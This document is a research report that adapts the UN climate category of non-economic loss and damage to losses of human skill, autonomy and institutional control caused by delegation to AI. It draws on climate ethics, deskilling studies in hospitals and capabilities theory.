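# Non-economic loss and damage as a template for valuing lost human agency

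## What climate negotiators mean by non-economic loss, and why it might fit AI

In climate policy, loss and damage means the harm from climate change that remains after countries have cut their emissions and adapted to the warming they could not prevent. Some of that harm, such as a ruined harvest or a flooded hotel, has a market price, but much of it does not. When a village loses its burial ground to the sea, for example, the national accounts stay the same. Negotiators under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty behind the yearly climate summits, call such unpriced harm non-economic loss, and they have been working out how to record it since 2012.

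AI may be causing similar losses. People and organisations hand work and decisions to AI systems, usually because the systems are quick, cheap or good at the job. Some of what they give up, such as the ability to do the job unaided, has no obvious market price either. Whether an account modelled on the climate category could record such losses depends on what that category includes and how those items came to be included.

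### From a compensation claim to a UN mechanism

Loss and damage entered the climate talks as a claim for compensation. In 1991, while governments were drafting the Convention, Vanuatu spoke for the Alliance of Small Island States and proposed an insurance scheme to compensate especially vulnerable countries for loss and damage from sea-level rise. Each contributing country's share would have depended on how much greenhouse gas it had emitted and what it could afford. The scheme was left out of the treaty, but the argument about payment continued. The London School of Economics explainer *Economic versus non-economic loss and damage* uses the lower-case phrase for the harm and the capitalised Loss and Damage for the debate over who should pay.

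The harm is a residual, and the economists Fankhauser, Dietz and Gradwell (2014), in *Non-economic losses in the context of the UNFCCC work programme*, set it out as part of a sum:

total cost of climate change = mitigation cost + adaptation cost + economic loss + non-economic loss

Mitigation means reducing emissions, adaptation means coping with the change that still occurs, and the last two terms together make up loss and damage. Spending on mitigation and adaptation reduces the residual damage, as when a sea wall limits flooding. Because storms and droughts do harm in any climate, the economists treat the residual as the difference between two distributions of risk, one for the damage people would face if the climate had not changed and one for the damage they face in the changed climate after mitigation and adaptation.

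The harm comes from both extreme events and slow-onset processes. An extreme event, such as a cyclone, has a date and a place. A slow-onset process, such as sea-level rise, builds up over years without any single triggering event. The list of slow-onset processes that governments agreed in Cancún in 2010 also includes rising temperatures, ocean acidification, retreating glaciers, salt in soils, land and forest degradation, biodiversity loss and the spread of deserts. The difference affects insurance payouts. UNFCCC's *Non-Economic Losses* (2024) describes funds in Mexico and Hawaii that insure coral reefs against storms and pay for repairs once the wind passes a set speed. Rising seas provide no such trigger, so communities on a shrinking coast may collect little or nothing as they lose land.

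Non-economic loss first got its own line of work through negotiations on slow-onset events. A negotiating text, UNFCCC (2012), mentions it under slow-onset events in a list of future work, and that year's summit asked for a technical paper on it. In 2013 the next summit set up the Warsaw International Mechanism for Loss and Damage to improve knowledge of how to manage the risks, bring the interested parties together, and strengthen action and support, including finance. A separate fund came later. The mechanism's Executive Committee has twenty government representatives. Serdeczny, in *Non-economic Loss and Damage and the Warsaw International Mechanism*, traces non-economic loss as a distinct theme through the committee's first two-year workplan, which ended in 2017, and into the five-year plan that followed. A dedicated expert group began work in 2021.

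### A definition by subtraction

The UNFCCC published the technical paper, *Non-economic losses in the context of the work programme* (FCCC/TP/2013/2), in October 2013. It defines economic losses as losses of resources, goods and services that people commonly trade in markets. Non-economic losses are, in the words of the UNFCCC's synopsis, "the remainder of items that are not economic" and that people do not commonly trade. Fankhauser and colleagues, who wrote the background study for the paper, explain that an economic loss can show up in gross domestic product and be valued at market prices, while a non-economic loss has no market price but may matter just as much to people's welfare.

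Because the category is a remainder within a remainder, its members have little in common except that nobody sells them. They include a human life, a species of frog and a sense of belonging to a valley. The 2013 work sorts the losses into eight types, grouped by whether they fall first on individuals, on society or on the environment. The examples below come from Fankhauser and colleagues.

| Falls first on | Type of loss | Example |
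|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Life | The Russian heatwave of 2010, which may have killed 55,000 people |
| Individuals | Health | Cholera epidemics that coincide with unusually warm coastal and lake water |
| Individuals | Human mobility | Relocation plans for the 2,000 inhabitants of the Carteret Islands in Papua New Guinea |
| Society | Territory | Rising seas that could flood or salt 12–15 per cent of farmland in the Nile Delta |
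| Society | Cultural heritage | Thousands of distinctive New Orleans houses that Hurricane Katrina damaged in 2005 |
| Society | Indigenous and local knowledge | Saami reindeer herding, as mild winters keep the animals from the lichen they eat |
| Environment | Biodiversity | The extinction of 110 frog species native to Costa Rica within about 20 years |
| Environment | Ecosystem services | The protection that coral reefs give to coastlines, as the sea turns more acidic |

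Human mobility is an awkward label, since the clearest loss under it is displacement, in which people are forced to leave home. The list is also open-ended, and the Mechanism has since added societal and cultural identity in UNFCCC's *An update to the technical paper on non-economic losses*.

The line between economic and non-economic loss is blurry. Fankhauser and colleagues call it "somewhat arbitrary" and give the example of farmland that turns salty, where the lost crops had a price but the knowledge of how to look after that land did not. *Economic and non-economic loss and damage* finds the two inseparable in the lives of affected people, though it credits the distinction with bringing less tangible things into research and policy. There is also no settled way to measure non-economic loss. The 2013 paper surveyed methods ranging from money values to plain description, and Mongabay India's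 *What is non-economic loss and damage* (2025) reports that there is still no common unit, though interest in finding ways to assess the losses is growing.

This definition of "non-economic" depends only on whether people commonly trade the thing in a market. It doesn't mention the climate, so it also makes sense for losses with other causes.

### Skill, governance and self-determination in the climate accounts

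The UNFCCC's 2024 update to the technical paper is narrower and more detailed than the original. It covers three groups of loss: biodiversity and ecosystem services, territory and habitability (whether land can still support life), and cultural heritage. Much of the material is case studies from 22 submissions received by April 2024 and 38 that an earlier committee had received. The update excludes loss of health and only briefly covers the further losses that each loss causes.

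Several of the cases concern losses that few people would think of as environmental. In Timbuktu, desertification is destroying the trees that builders traditionally used, and residents have turned to imported concrete and steel. The UNFCCC classifies this as a loss of cultural skills, because builders who cannot get the old materials have less chance to pass on the craft. Among the Maasai in Kenya, three linked rites of passage prepare young men for their future role in society. Drought has killed many cattle and impoverished their owners, so families donate fewer animals for the rites, and the rites may not last. The UNFCCC classifies this as a loss of social value and traditional governance.

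The River Semliki, between Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, is widening and changing course, and Ugandan farmers are losing land across the border. The UNFCCC argues that a people that loses territory also loses some of its capacity for political self-determination, because that capacity depends on having jurisdiction over a place.

The word "agency" appears in this literature too. Fankhauser and colleagues define agency for people displaced by climate change as the ability to control one's location and livelihood, and they explicitly call it a non-economic item. The UNFCCC places it under dignity, beside mobility, sovereignty and identity. 10 New Insights in Climate Science's *Loss and damage* lists it among losses that economic terms cannot capture.

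A loss of human agency therefore fits the category without any special argument, but the cause is different with AI. In the climate examples, people lose a skill or a say because they have first lost something physical, such as trees, cattle or a riverbank. With AI, nothing physical has to disappear. Timbuktu is the closest climate example because imported concrete and steel arrived there as a substitute. The residents can still build houses, but they stand to lose the knowledge of how to build without the imports. That reading goes further than the UN's own, which treats the concrete and steel as a consequence of desertification.

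### Three things that people can lose to AI

In writing about AI, human agency usually means individual choice. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024) defines it as the capacity to act on one's own volition and to choose and pursue one's own way of life. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from AI, has an entry called "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people who delegate key decisions to AI and may then feel disempowered or become "cognitively enfeebled". A comparison with climate losses needs a wider definition, because communities and states suffer those losses as well as individuals. This report uses a working definition with three parts: skill, autonomy and institutional control. No standard source supplies this definition.

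Skill is what a person can do competently without AI help. A manager who has let a chatbot write every awkward letter for three years may no longer be able to write one alone. This is usually called deskilling, in which an existing skill declines, or a newcomer never acquires it, because a tool does the work.

Autonomy is the capacity to form one's own judgements and act on one's own values. Someone who asks an assistant how to vote, which school to choose and whether to leave a partner, and accepts the answer each time, may write well and still hold few opinions they have worked out for themselves.

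Institutional control is the ability of people in an organisation or state to understand, contest, change or take back what it does. Suppose a housing office lets software rank its applicants. If after some years nobody on the staff can tell a family why it came last, or rank the applicants by hand, the office has lost control of its decisions, even if every employee is able and independent-minded.

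### How far the comparison holds

As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply the UN's category of non-economic loss to AI, though parts of the comparison exist. *AI Harmonics* (2025) separates tangible from intangible harms in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a risk-prediction system wrongly marked thousands of families as fraudsters. The families lost money and also suffered unequal treatment. This distinction resembles the one between economic and non-economic loss, but the paper applies it only to what happened to the families and doesn't address the control the state lost.

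The closest work is Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). Borrowing a scheme from Louis Pauly, Tran sorts risks by their complexity and by how long an effective response takes. Gradual AI harms, such as the erosion of reliable public knowledge, fall in the same class as environmental degradation because they are complex, diffuse and easy to put off dealing with. Tran also uses the term "slow-onset". But Tran is writing about compensation for harm across borders, with vaccine-injury schemes and nuclear liability among the models, and leaves out the losses of those who deploy the systems. An office that loses control of its decisions through its own software would therefore not be covered. The case for extending the climate category to AI is an inference from two literatures with little overlap, so each step needs to be justified.

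The best-supported similarity between climate loss and the loss of human agency to AI is that both can happen slowly. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed a North American hospital system through its first year with software that drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. Forty-two doctors, physicists, treatment planners and administrators took part in interviews, workshops and think-aloud sessions. At first, planning became 15 per cent faster, the charts of radiation dose improved and staff reported more confidence. After a few months, one specialist said, "My intuition is rusting," and admitted to approving plans too quickly. Ehsan and colleagues call such effects asymptomatic because they don't show up in standard performance metrics, and report that they developed into weaker manual skills and a shaken professional identity.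 The methods were qualitative, so the study is better evidence that clinicians noticed a decline than of how large it was. The study also suggests a difference from sea-level rise, because the software behind the loss also produced the good figures that hid it.

The loss accumulates in the same way. Approving one machine-made plan does not detectably reduce an oncologist's skill, but approving them for a year might, and the loss would be too gradual to date.

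Skill is a partial exception to the absence of a price, since an economist could fairly object that skilled labour is widely traded. But employers are buying the work, and if software keeps it up to standard, pay and output may not change even as workers lose the ability to do it without the software. Like the salty farmland, skill then has both an economic and a non-economic value. A person's own judgement, or an official's power to reverse a decision, is much harder to find on any market.

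Both fields include reversible and irreversible losses. Fankhauser and colleagues name territory and cultural items among the things that may be lost permanently, while repair crews can restore a storm-damaged reef. A clinician with a rusty skill could presumably regain it through practice. Recovery is harder for a hospital where nobody remembers the unaided method or can teach it. The most extreme case is gradual disempowerment, the thesis of Kulveit et al. (2025), in *Position*, that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step until the loss is "effectively irreversible".

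The climate sum also carries over, up to a point. The counterpart of mitigation would be to delegate less. The counterpart of adaptation would be to keep human judgement active while using the tool. Ehsan and colleagues tried a version of this when clinicians raised concerns, adding a display of who had done what to a plan, when and why. Whatever people still lost would be the residual to record. But the climate sum has no separate term for benefits. Warming brings a few, such as fewer deaths from cold in some northern populations, and an account of climate harm can treat them as minor. An account of delegation to AI has to give benefits more weight, since they are the reason people delegate.

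People have also often chosen these benefits. No islander chose to have the sea rise, and Vanuatu's 1991 claim rested on the fact that other countries had produced most of the emissions. But the manager who loses the skill of writing letters is also the person who saved the time. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that no reward can adequately compensate for lost autonomy, using the example of the happy slave. Slave owners in the American South claimed that some slaves were happy, and that shelter, food and education made up for their lost freedom. Hardly anyone now accepts that defence, even for a slave who really was happy. The example shows that benefits alone don't prove that a loss of freedom has been made up for. It does not, however, apply to most uses of AI, because owners imposed slavery by force and it governed a whole life, whereas a person who lets software plan the week's meals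 can stop at any time.

Climate scholars have already faced the problem of consent in studying migration. Fankhauser and colleagues count displacement as the clearest loss but are less sure about voluntary migration, which can be a sensible way to adapt. They add that even a planned relocation may impair agency if the residents oppose it. Blocher and Gharbaoui (2025), in *Non-economic losses*, likewise put the values and choices of affected people at the centre of any response to displacement. Much delegation to AI is neither fully free nor fully forced. An employee whose firm has bought AI software and set targets that assume its use has agreed to use it in roughly the sense that a farmer agrees to leave a field that no longer produces a crop.

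## Deciding when a change in human ability is a loss

People often stop being able to do things, and usually nobody minds. Few office workers can still take shorthand, and few drivers could start a car with a crank. An account of lost agency that listed every ability to fall out of use would mostly record changes in technology, so it needs a criterion for which changes count as losses.

The UN's definition of non-economic loss doesn't help us decide whether a change is a loss, because it covers only whether people trade a thing and leaves open why its disappearance would be bad. In *The ethics of climate change loss and damage*, Düvel and García-Portela find a similar gap in the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. The panel defines losses and damages as "adverse" impacts, but deciding which impacts are adverse requires a judgment about what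 is worth having, which can't be settled by measuring sea level.

The climate literature offers three criteria for deciding when a change is a loss. The comparative criterion is whether the change leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. The threshold criterion is whether it pushes someone below the minimum needed for a dignified life. The value criterion is whether something valuable disappears, even if nobody suffers for it.

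### Being worse off than otherwise

*Compensating for climate change loss and damage* (Page and Heyward, 2016) gives an early philosophical definition of loss and damage as "unjustified disruptions in the lives of individuals and communities" that are attributable to human-caused climate change and remain after people have tried to mitigate and adapt.

On this view, climate change disrupts human ends, the things people want to do or be. A river matters because it serves such ends, and it can serve several at once. One person drinks from it, another swims in it, and a third reveres it as the home of a goddess.

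Something else might replace a means to an end, but nothing can quite replace a constituent of the end. In a 2005 petition, Inuit groups described the decline of the caribou they hunt. As food, caribou are a means, and local shops sell other food. But the groups had also built specialist skills and a distinctive way of life around the hunt, so Page and Heyward treat it as a constituent of Inuit culture. They hold that losing a constituent is worse than losing a means, other things being equal.

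In Page and Heyward's account, compensation should leave victims as well off as they would have been without the disruption, so someone has to compare victims' lives with an estimate of how those lives would otherwise have gone. Page and Heyward also count only disruptions to conditions that people could reasonably rely on when they made their plans, since otherwise anyone with eccentric expectations could make a claim.

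Much of this applies easily to AI. Patients reasonably rely on someone at the hospital being able to read a scan, while hardly any ferry passengers rely on the captain knowing how to navigate by the stars. It is harder to show that AI caused a loss. A hospital's detection rate may fall after it buys AI software because its patients have changed or its best doctors have retired. Page and Heyward face the same difficulty with storms, which would happen without climate change too, and one of their answers is that a cause need only have made the harm more likely. An investigator could apply that standard to delegation. The word "unjustified" is the hardest to apply, because people usually delegate by choice.

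### Falling below a threshold

The comparative criterion faces the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in 1984. Past emissions came from trains, cars and factories, which also affected who met whom and so who was born. An islander born in 2005 may now have a flooding home, but without a century of fossil fuels their parents would probably never have met. The islander would then not have existed, so the emissions cannot have made them worse off than they would otherwise have been. By the comparative criterion, the islander has suffered no harm.

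García-Portela (2024), in *A Minimal Capabilities-Based Account of Loss and Damage*, avoids the non-identity problem by defining harm without comparing a person's life to what would have happened otherwise. On this account, a person is harmed when something pushes them below the level sufficient for a decent and dignified life, so the flooded islander counts as harmed. García-Portela thinks the threshold is useful even to people who aren't troubled by the non-identity problem, because it sets priorities. A multimillionaire who loses one of twenty houses to a flood is worse off than before but has a weak claim on public money.

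How far AI raises the non-identity problem depends on who bears the loss. A doctor whose skill fades and a trainee who never acquires it would both have existed without AI, so their abilities can be compared with what they would have been otherwise. That comparison may fail for people not yet born. If AI changes where people work and how they meet, someone born in 2050 into a country whose officials can't work without AI may owe their existence to those same changes.

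The threshold applies to capabilities, a term that the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum use for real opportunities to do or be something. In Sen's example, a person who fasts by choice may be as hungry as a person who has no food, but the person fasting could eat and so keeps the capability. García-Portela adopts Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, four of which bear on agency. The links in the last column are inferences.

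| Capability | What Nussbaum includes | Part of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Practical reason | Forming a conception of the good and reflecting critically on one's plans | Autonomy |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Using one's mind to experience and produce works of one's own choice | Autonomy and some skills |
| Control over one's political environment | Taking an effective part in the political choices that govern one's life | Institutional control |
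| Control over one's material environment | Holding property and seeking work on an equal basis with others | Skill, where work depends on it |

García-Portela also matches the list to the UN's seven types of non-economic loss. The comparison pairs practical reason with four of them: displacement, territory, cultural heritage and indigenous knowledge. It pairs control over one's environment with displacement and territory.

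This approach fits AI less closely than the table suggests. Nussbaum's list doesn't include specific skills, and nobody needs to read scans to live with dignity, so a skill counts only if it supports a capability on the list. Only people have capabilities, so a government agency cannot fall below the threshold, though the people who depend on it can. García-Portela leaves open where the threshold lies and how to measure it, as questions for further research.

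For AI, though, the greater weakness is that the criterion misses large declines in ability that leave a person above the threshold for a dignified life. A superb diagnostician who becomes a mediocre one still leads a dignified life. García-Portela can accept this because the account is only meant to show that loss occurs when someone falls below the threshold, and perhaps in other cases too.

### Losing something valuable when nobody suffers

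Both of these criteria require that someone be harmed, and some climate losses don't seem to harm anyone. For example, a frog species can die out in a forest that nobody visits. Düvel and García-Portela concede that the main philosophical accounts of loss and damage, including García-Portela's own, are based on effects on people and would need amending to cover such a case. They cite the philosopher McShane among those who argue that a species may have value whether or not anyone prizes it or benefits from it.

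*Harmless Loss* (Green and Meyer, 2024) distinguishes loss from harm. It defines a loss as any reduction in the features of a thing, however small, and a harm as a significant reduction in the wellbeing of a human or another living being with moral status. Harmless losses include trivial setbacks, losses of goods other than wellbeing, and losses to agents that are not human. If institutions count as such agents, an office can lose something in its own right.

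Under such a broad definition, shorthand and the crank would count as losses again. Green and Meyer address this by proposing that decision-makers ignore harmless losses unless they have a special duty to avoid them. A museum plausibly has such a duty towards its collection, and a medical school might have one towards the skills it teaches.

The value criterion also needs a safeguard against error, because people can value things that are not valuable. For example, a clinic's staff may take pride in a manual technique that never worked. They would be upset if the technique disappeared, but its disappearance would not be a loss.

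### Celestial navigation and GPS

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the best argument against counting every lost skill as a loss. It argues that someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining access to GPS has been deskilled but not disempowered.

Their reason comes from a definition they devised for analysing conversations with the chatbot Claude. Under this definition, people are disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not match their values. Losing a skill matters only if the skill was integral to forming accurate beliefs, making authentic value judgements, or acting on those values. Sailors with GPS know where they are better than their predecessors did, and they can still sail wherever they like.

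History suggests that relying on external supports is not in itself a loss. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) points out that people have used such supports since the invention of writing, and that these supports have become part of human intelligence. The paper sees the danger of AI in unstructured delegation, where people hand over evaluation itself without developing new ways to keep using their own judgement. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also observes that people working with AI are often more capable than people working alone. Anyone who wants to count a lost skill as a loss has to explain why it still counts despite that gain.

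For the individual sailor it probably does. But the conclusion depends partly on what Sharma and colleagues were able to study. Privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations, so they defined disempowerment by what happens to a person in a given situation and explicitly set aside the person's underlying capacities. Skill is one of those capacities, and it can decline over hundreds of situations that each turn out well. The researchers do accept that disempowering episodes compound over time.

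Another objection is that sailors now depend on a provider. The United States government runs GPS and could in principle withdraw it. Yet other countries run rival satellite systems, and dependence alone can hardly be the loss, since people also depend on bakers for bread. García-Portela's treatment of risk suggests when dependence becomes a loss. A farmer who is short of water may give up farming because another bad season would mean bankruptcy. García-Portela counts this as a loss even though no bankruptcy has happened, because the risk has already closed off a way of life. By the same reasoning, an office that accepts every price rise from its software supplier because it could not function without the software has already lost some control, even if the software never fails.

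A better reason to count a lost skill as a loss is that someone needs it to check the tool. Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this irony to AI. Newcomers may never learn enough to catch a mistake. Checking also takes confidence. In the hospital study by Ehsan and colleagues, a physicist said, "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree."

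A sailor can check GPS against a lighthouse, but if a cancer-detection model misses a tumour that the doctor can no longer spot either, the mistake may go unnoticed until the patient falls ill. The doctor's lost skill was integral to perceiving reality accurately, so it meets the condition that Sharma and colleagues set. Their argument still holds, but it applies to fewer cases than the example of the stars suggests.

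The need for checking also makes the loss collective. If one doctor in a thousand can no longer read a scan unaided, the others can still check the software, but once the last doctor loses the skill, nobody can. The same decline in one person's skill therefore matters far more when few others still have it.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes how a profession could lose a skill without anyone being careless. Decision-makers have good reason to delegate first to whichever system frees the most of their attention, so the same narrow skill may always be the first they lose. The paper expresses the hope that attention to virtue and character could turn this into re-skilling, in which people lose technical skills but gain better judgement. That might be good for the person, but better judgement would not by itself enable anyone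 to spot a tumour.

Finally, some people value a skill for more than its results. In parts of the Pacific, navigating without instruments is a living tradition, and a GPS receiver replaces only its practical use. In Page and Heyward's terms, the skill is a constituent of an end, like the caribou hunt. University of Stirling's *Stirling study shows link between ecological grief and climate justice* reports a related argument that people can form attachments to places that shape their wellbeing. People could plausibly form similar attachments to a craft.

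Page and Heyward recommend finding out whether something is a constituent by listening to how people describe it. People who hold a piece of land sacred will tell stories about it, while people who only use it will explain what it is good for. This test seems reasonable for a burial ground, but it is less reliable for a profession, whose members have a motive to tell such stories to protect their jobs.

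### When people choose to delegate

People often choose to delegate, and that choice affects what others owe them. Mintz-Woo argues that climate harms warrant transfers of money because the people affected could not influence the volume of emissions. By that reasoning, someone who delegates freely and bears all the resulting harm has no claim on anyone else. Patients and benefit claimants are closer to people harmed by climate change, since they live with the results of other people's decisions to delegate.

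A person can suffer a loss without having a claim. A patient who agrees to an amputation to stop gangrene has made a sensible choice but has still lost a leg. Consent may justify the loss and so take it outside Page and Heyward's definition, which covers only unjustified disruptions. An account of lost agency would do better to record the loss and the consent separately, because both will matter in a later argument about who owes what.

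Consent is also weaker when people give it in small steps. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, notes that each act of delegation may be reasonable and even efficient, while together they erode the skill. A doctor who accepts the software's reading of a scan agrees to save a few minutes, but nobody asks whether the doctor also agrees to be unable to read scans alone in five years.

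Sen's fasting example helps show how delegation can lead to a loss, although García-Portela does not apply it to skills. A person who fasts can eat tomorrow, so the choice leaves the opportunity intact. Delegation also begins as a free decision not to exercise an ability, but people keep skills by using them, so the ability disappears if delegation goes on long enough. A doctor who keeps choosing not to read scans alone will eventually be unable to, probably without noticing the change.

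Page and Heyward answer a similar objection about people who stay on dangerous coasts. Many cannot afford to move, so it is wrong to say they choose to remain. Where a village is older than public knowledge of climate change, its people could also reasonably expect their children to live there.

Both answers also apply to AI, the first because workplaces can set schedules that depend on the software's speed. When the hospital staff in Ehsan and colleagues' study discussed this, one participant said, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." Another asked what would happen when the AI failed and they had forgotten how to think. Participants then recalled near-misses they had never connected with fading skill, which suggests they had not known what they were agreeing to. Sharma and colleagues likewise do not object to deference itself, but think it is more likely to do harm without informed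 consent or adequate safeguards. Doctors who adopt such software today have had more warning than the first users did, so their consent should count for more.

### Three criteria and three cases

The criteria lead to different conclusions about the sailor, a doctor who has become worse at finding cancer unaided, and a benefits agency that can no longer decide claims without its model. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* discusses a contested study that found a decline like the doctor's in colonoscopy. These conclusions are inferences, because the climate papers do not discuss AI.

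| Case | Worse off than otherwise? | Below the threshold? | Something valuable gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor who cannot navigate by the stars | No, unless satellite navigation fails | No | Only if the knowledge dies out, or is part of a tradition |
| Doctor who finds fewer cancers unaided | Yes when the software is off, perhaps not when it is on | Not the doctor, but possibly a patient with a missed cancer | Yes |
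| Agency that cannot decide claims without its model | Not while the model works well | Yes, for claimants who fall into hardship because nobody can correct a wrong decision | Yes |

The agency is the clearest example of the disagreement. Suppose its model decides every claim correctly and in half the time. Claimants are better off than they would otherwise have been, and the model has pushed none of them below the threshold. There is no loss by the first two criteria until the model makes mistakes, or until parliament changes the law and nobody can work out what the model should now do. By then the staff who once decided claims by hand may have left. An account that used only the comparative criterion would record the loss only once it was hard to reverse.

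One could repair the comparative criterion by comparing what the agency could do without its model last year and this year, instead of comparing its results. That would detect the loss early. But it would also include the sailor's decline in navigating by the stars, which brings back the problem of counting too many changes as losses.

The threshold criterion most clearly identifies a loss when the model makes mistakes. People who apply for benefits are often close to the minimum already, and a wrongful refusal can leave them without food or shelter, both of which Nussbaum lists under bodily health. The criterion is least useful for judging the doctor's case, because the doctor's own life remains well above the minimum.

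Combining the three works better than using any one alone. An account could record a change as a loss if the change pushes someone below the threshold or removes an ability that somebody has a special duty to preserve, and then use the comparison to estimate the size of the loss. Plausibly, a public agency has a duty to be able to explain and change its own decisions, and the medical profession has a duty to be able to check its instruments. Both cases would therefore count as losses, while the ordinary sailor's would not. There might also be a loss when someone lets an assistant make every important decision, if they could no longer form and examine their own plans, because practical reason is on Nussbaum's list. This proposal builds on García-Portela and on Green and Meyer, and it depends heavily on agreement about who has which duties.

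### Reversible losses and compensable losses

Climate scholars often call a harm a loss if it is irreversible and a damage if people can repair it. But "repair" can mean either reversing the harm by restoring the earlier state or compensating for it with something else.

Birkmann, Jamshed and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing climate-related non-economic loss and damage*, arrange losses along two axes, severity and compensability, and discuss reversibility in the accompanying text. Their examples are social networks and identity. Money cannot restore the ties between neighbours scattered by a flood, but community programmes can help people restore those ties or form new ones. The loss of a social network is therefore partly reversible and partly compensable, more so for young people, who make new friends more easily. They judge the loss of identity to be neither reversible nor compensable.

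In both examples the two properties go together, but they need not. Puig (2022), in *Re-conceptualizing climate change-driven "loss and damage"*, allows that damage can be irreversible and still reparable. Page and Heyward describe how this might work for someone forced out of a valued occupation by persistent drought. Nobody can restore the old working life, but education and training might lead to an equally satisfying one. They regard this as second best because it helps people change their lives when they wanted to continue them.

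Losses from AI would differ on the two axes. The loss of celestial navigation is reversible, since a sailor can learn it from a book, and GPS already compensates for the loss in most uses. A translator whose trade disappears shortly before retirement may never get it back, but could perhaps find equally rewarding work. The loss of autonomy may follow the opposite pattern. Someone who has let an assistant make every important choice for ten years can start choosing again, but nothing obviously makes up for those years. Sharma and colleagues describe how people who act on values that are not their own can end up in circumstances that reflect those values, and they compare this to losing oneself for decades in a relationship.

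Severity is also separate from reversibility. A manager's lost skill at writing difficult letters and an agency's lost control over its decisions might be equally reversible, but the agency's loss affects far more people, and more deeply.

A loss can also become less reversible without getting larger. The agency can go back to deciding claims by hand only while it still has some experienced staff, the written rules and the old case files. If a register listed a doctor's faded skill as recoverable in 2026, the entry might need correcting ten years later because the last good teacher had retired, even if the skill itself had not changed.

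## Sorting the losses into categories

The headings in a register of losses affect what people report. If a hospital's form has boxes only for injuries, costs and complaints, nobody is likely to report that a doctor is getting worse at reading scans unaided. Climate researchers have proposed several alternatives to the UN's eight types, some of which give agency its own heading.

### Separating a loss from its cause

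In *Non-Economic Loss and Damage in the Context of Climate Change*, Serdeczny, Waters and Chan (2016) compared the UN's list with two others, one based largely on expert judgement and one on interviews and group discussions in south-west Bangladesh. All three lists included health and biodiversity but differed on much else. Serdeczny and colleagues suspect that the training of each list's writers explains some of the differences. Anthropologists are used to the idea that people can lose their identity along with a place, while economists may prefer items with clearer definitions. Lists of losses from AI will probably also differ depending on whether a doctor, an economist or a philosopher writes them.

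The lists also mixed losses with the processes that lead to them. Fankhauser and colleagues, for example, count displacement itself as a loss. Serdeczny and colleagues object that this leaves open what people lose when they have to move, and that asking this question reveals other items, such as security and agency. The question is just as useful for AI, because automation, delegation and overreliance are all processes, and at least the first two can happen without anyone losing something they need.

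Serdeczny and colleagues sorted nearly thirty items into ten broad categories. They asked whether each item is material, and whether people value it for itself or for what it helps them achieve.

| | Valued for itself | Valued for what it helps achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Human life, meaningful places, cultural artefacts, biodiversity | Communal sites, production sites, ecosystem services |
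| Non-material | Intrinsic values, such as dignity | Agency, identity |

They define agency as the capability to engage meaningfully with the world and to change it, and identity as a combination of knowing and belonging. In a later chapter, Serdeczny places sovereignty, education and the ability to solve problems collectively under agency, and local knowledge and traditions under identity. By that scheme, a benefits agency's control over its own decisions would count as agency, while a doctor's skill at reading scans would be closer to identity.

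The column a loss falls in affects which remedies could work. Serdeczny and colleagues doubt that making a community more resilient will relieve its sense of loss over its heritage. Similarly, good software can serve the purpose a skill once served, but it doesn't help someone who valued practising the skill. Serdeczny and colleagues put agency in the right-hand column because it promotes other goals, including wellbeing, though they accept that such judgements vary between cultures. The example of the happy slave in *When Autonomy Breaks* suggests that autonomy, at least, belongs in the left-hand column.

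The rows of the climate scheme are harder to carry over to lost agency. In that scheme, a non-material loss always follows from some physical change. This connection mattered in court after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989 and Alaska Natives claimed they had lost part of their culture. Judge Holland rejected the claim on the ground that culture was "deeply embedded in the mind and the heart", where environmental factors could not affect it. Serdeczny and colleagues reply that culture depends on physical objects and places.

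That reply won't work for AI, because software can weaken a skill without damaging anything physical. A judge could say that a doctor's skill is in the doctor's head and the software never touched it. A better reply is that skills depend on practice, which software can take away. An account of lost agency would then treat regular practice the way the climate accounts treat land and sea.

### Starting from people's own accounts

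Tschakert, Ellis and colleagues (2019), in *One thousand ways to experience loss*, started from people's experiences of harm. According to a summary by oceanbites, *One thousand ways to experience climate loss* (2019), the researchers first listed personal and cultural values that climate change threatens, then examined the interviews, surveys and discussions in 106 published case studies covering nearly 50 countries. They found more than a thousand ways in which people had experienced harm. Puig (2023), in *Assessing climate change-driven losses and damages*, counts twenty categories of value in the resulting inventory, which includes "self-determination and influence".

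Tschakert and colleagues also graded each harm by whether the valued thing was at risk, damaged or lost. A register for AI could use the same grades. If a hospital's senior doctors still read scans well but its trainees rarely read one unaided, the skill is at risk. Recording it at that stage would leave time to protect it.

However, an inventory built from case studies depends on who did the research and whom they studied. Loss of identity came up in 58 per cent of the studies from high-income countries and in none of those from low-income countries, where researchers wrote more about health, economic opportunity and survival. Tschakert and colleagues blame unequal research, which they think leaves intangible harm among the poorest people underrepresented, though people in greater need may simply have had more urgent losses to report. The evidence on AI and fading skill may be similarly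 skewed. The hospital studies discussed so far cover highly trained professionals in North America and Poland, so we can learn little from them about call-centre workers in Manila.

Twenty categories are also a lot for a government office to work with. McNamara, Westoby and Chandra (2020), in *Exploring climate-driven non-economic loss and damage in the Pacific Islands*, use five. They grouped the UN's types into pairs, added a pair of their own (sense of place and social cohesion), and sorted 55 publications on the Pacific into these categories. They placed 24 under human mobility and territory, 16 under cultural heritage and Indigenous knowledge, 13 under life and health, 13 under biodiversity and ecosystem services, and 9 under sense of place and social cohesion. Some publications counted under more than one category.

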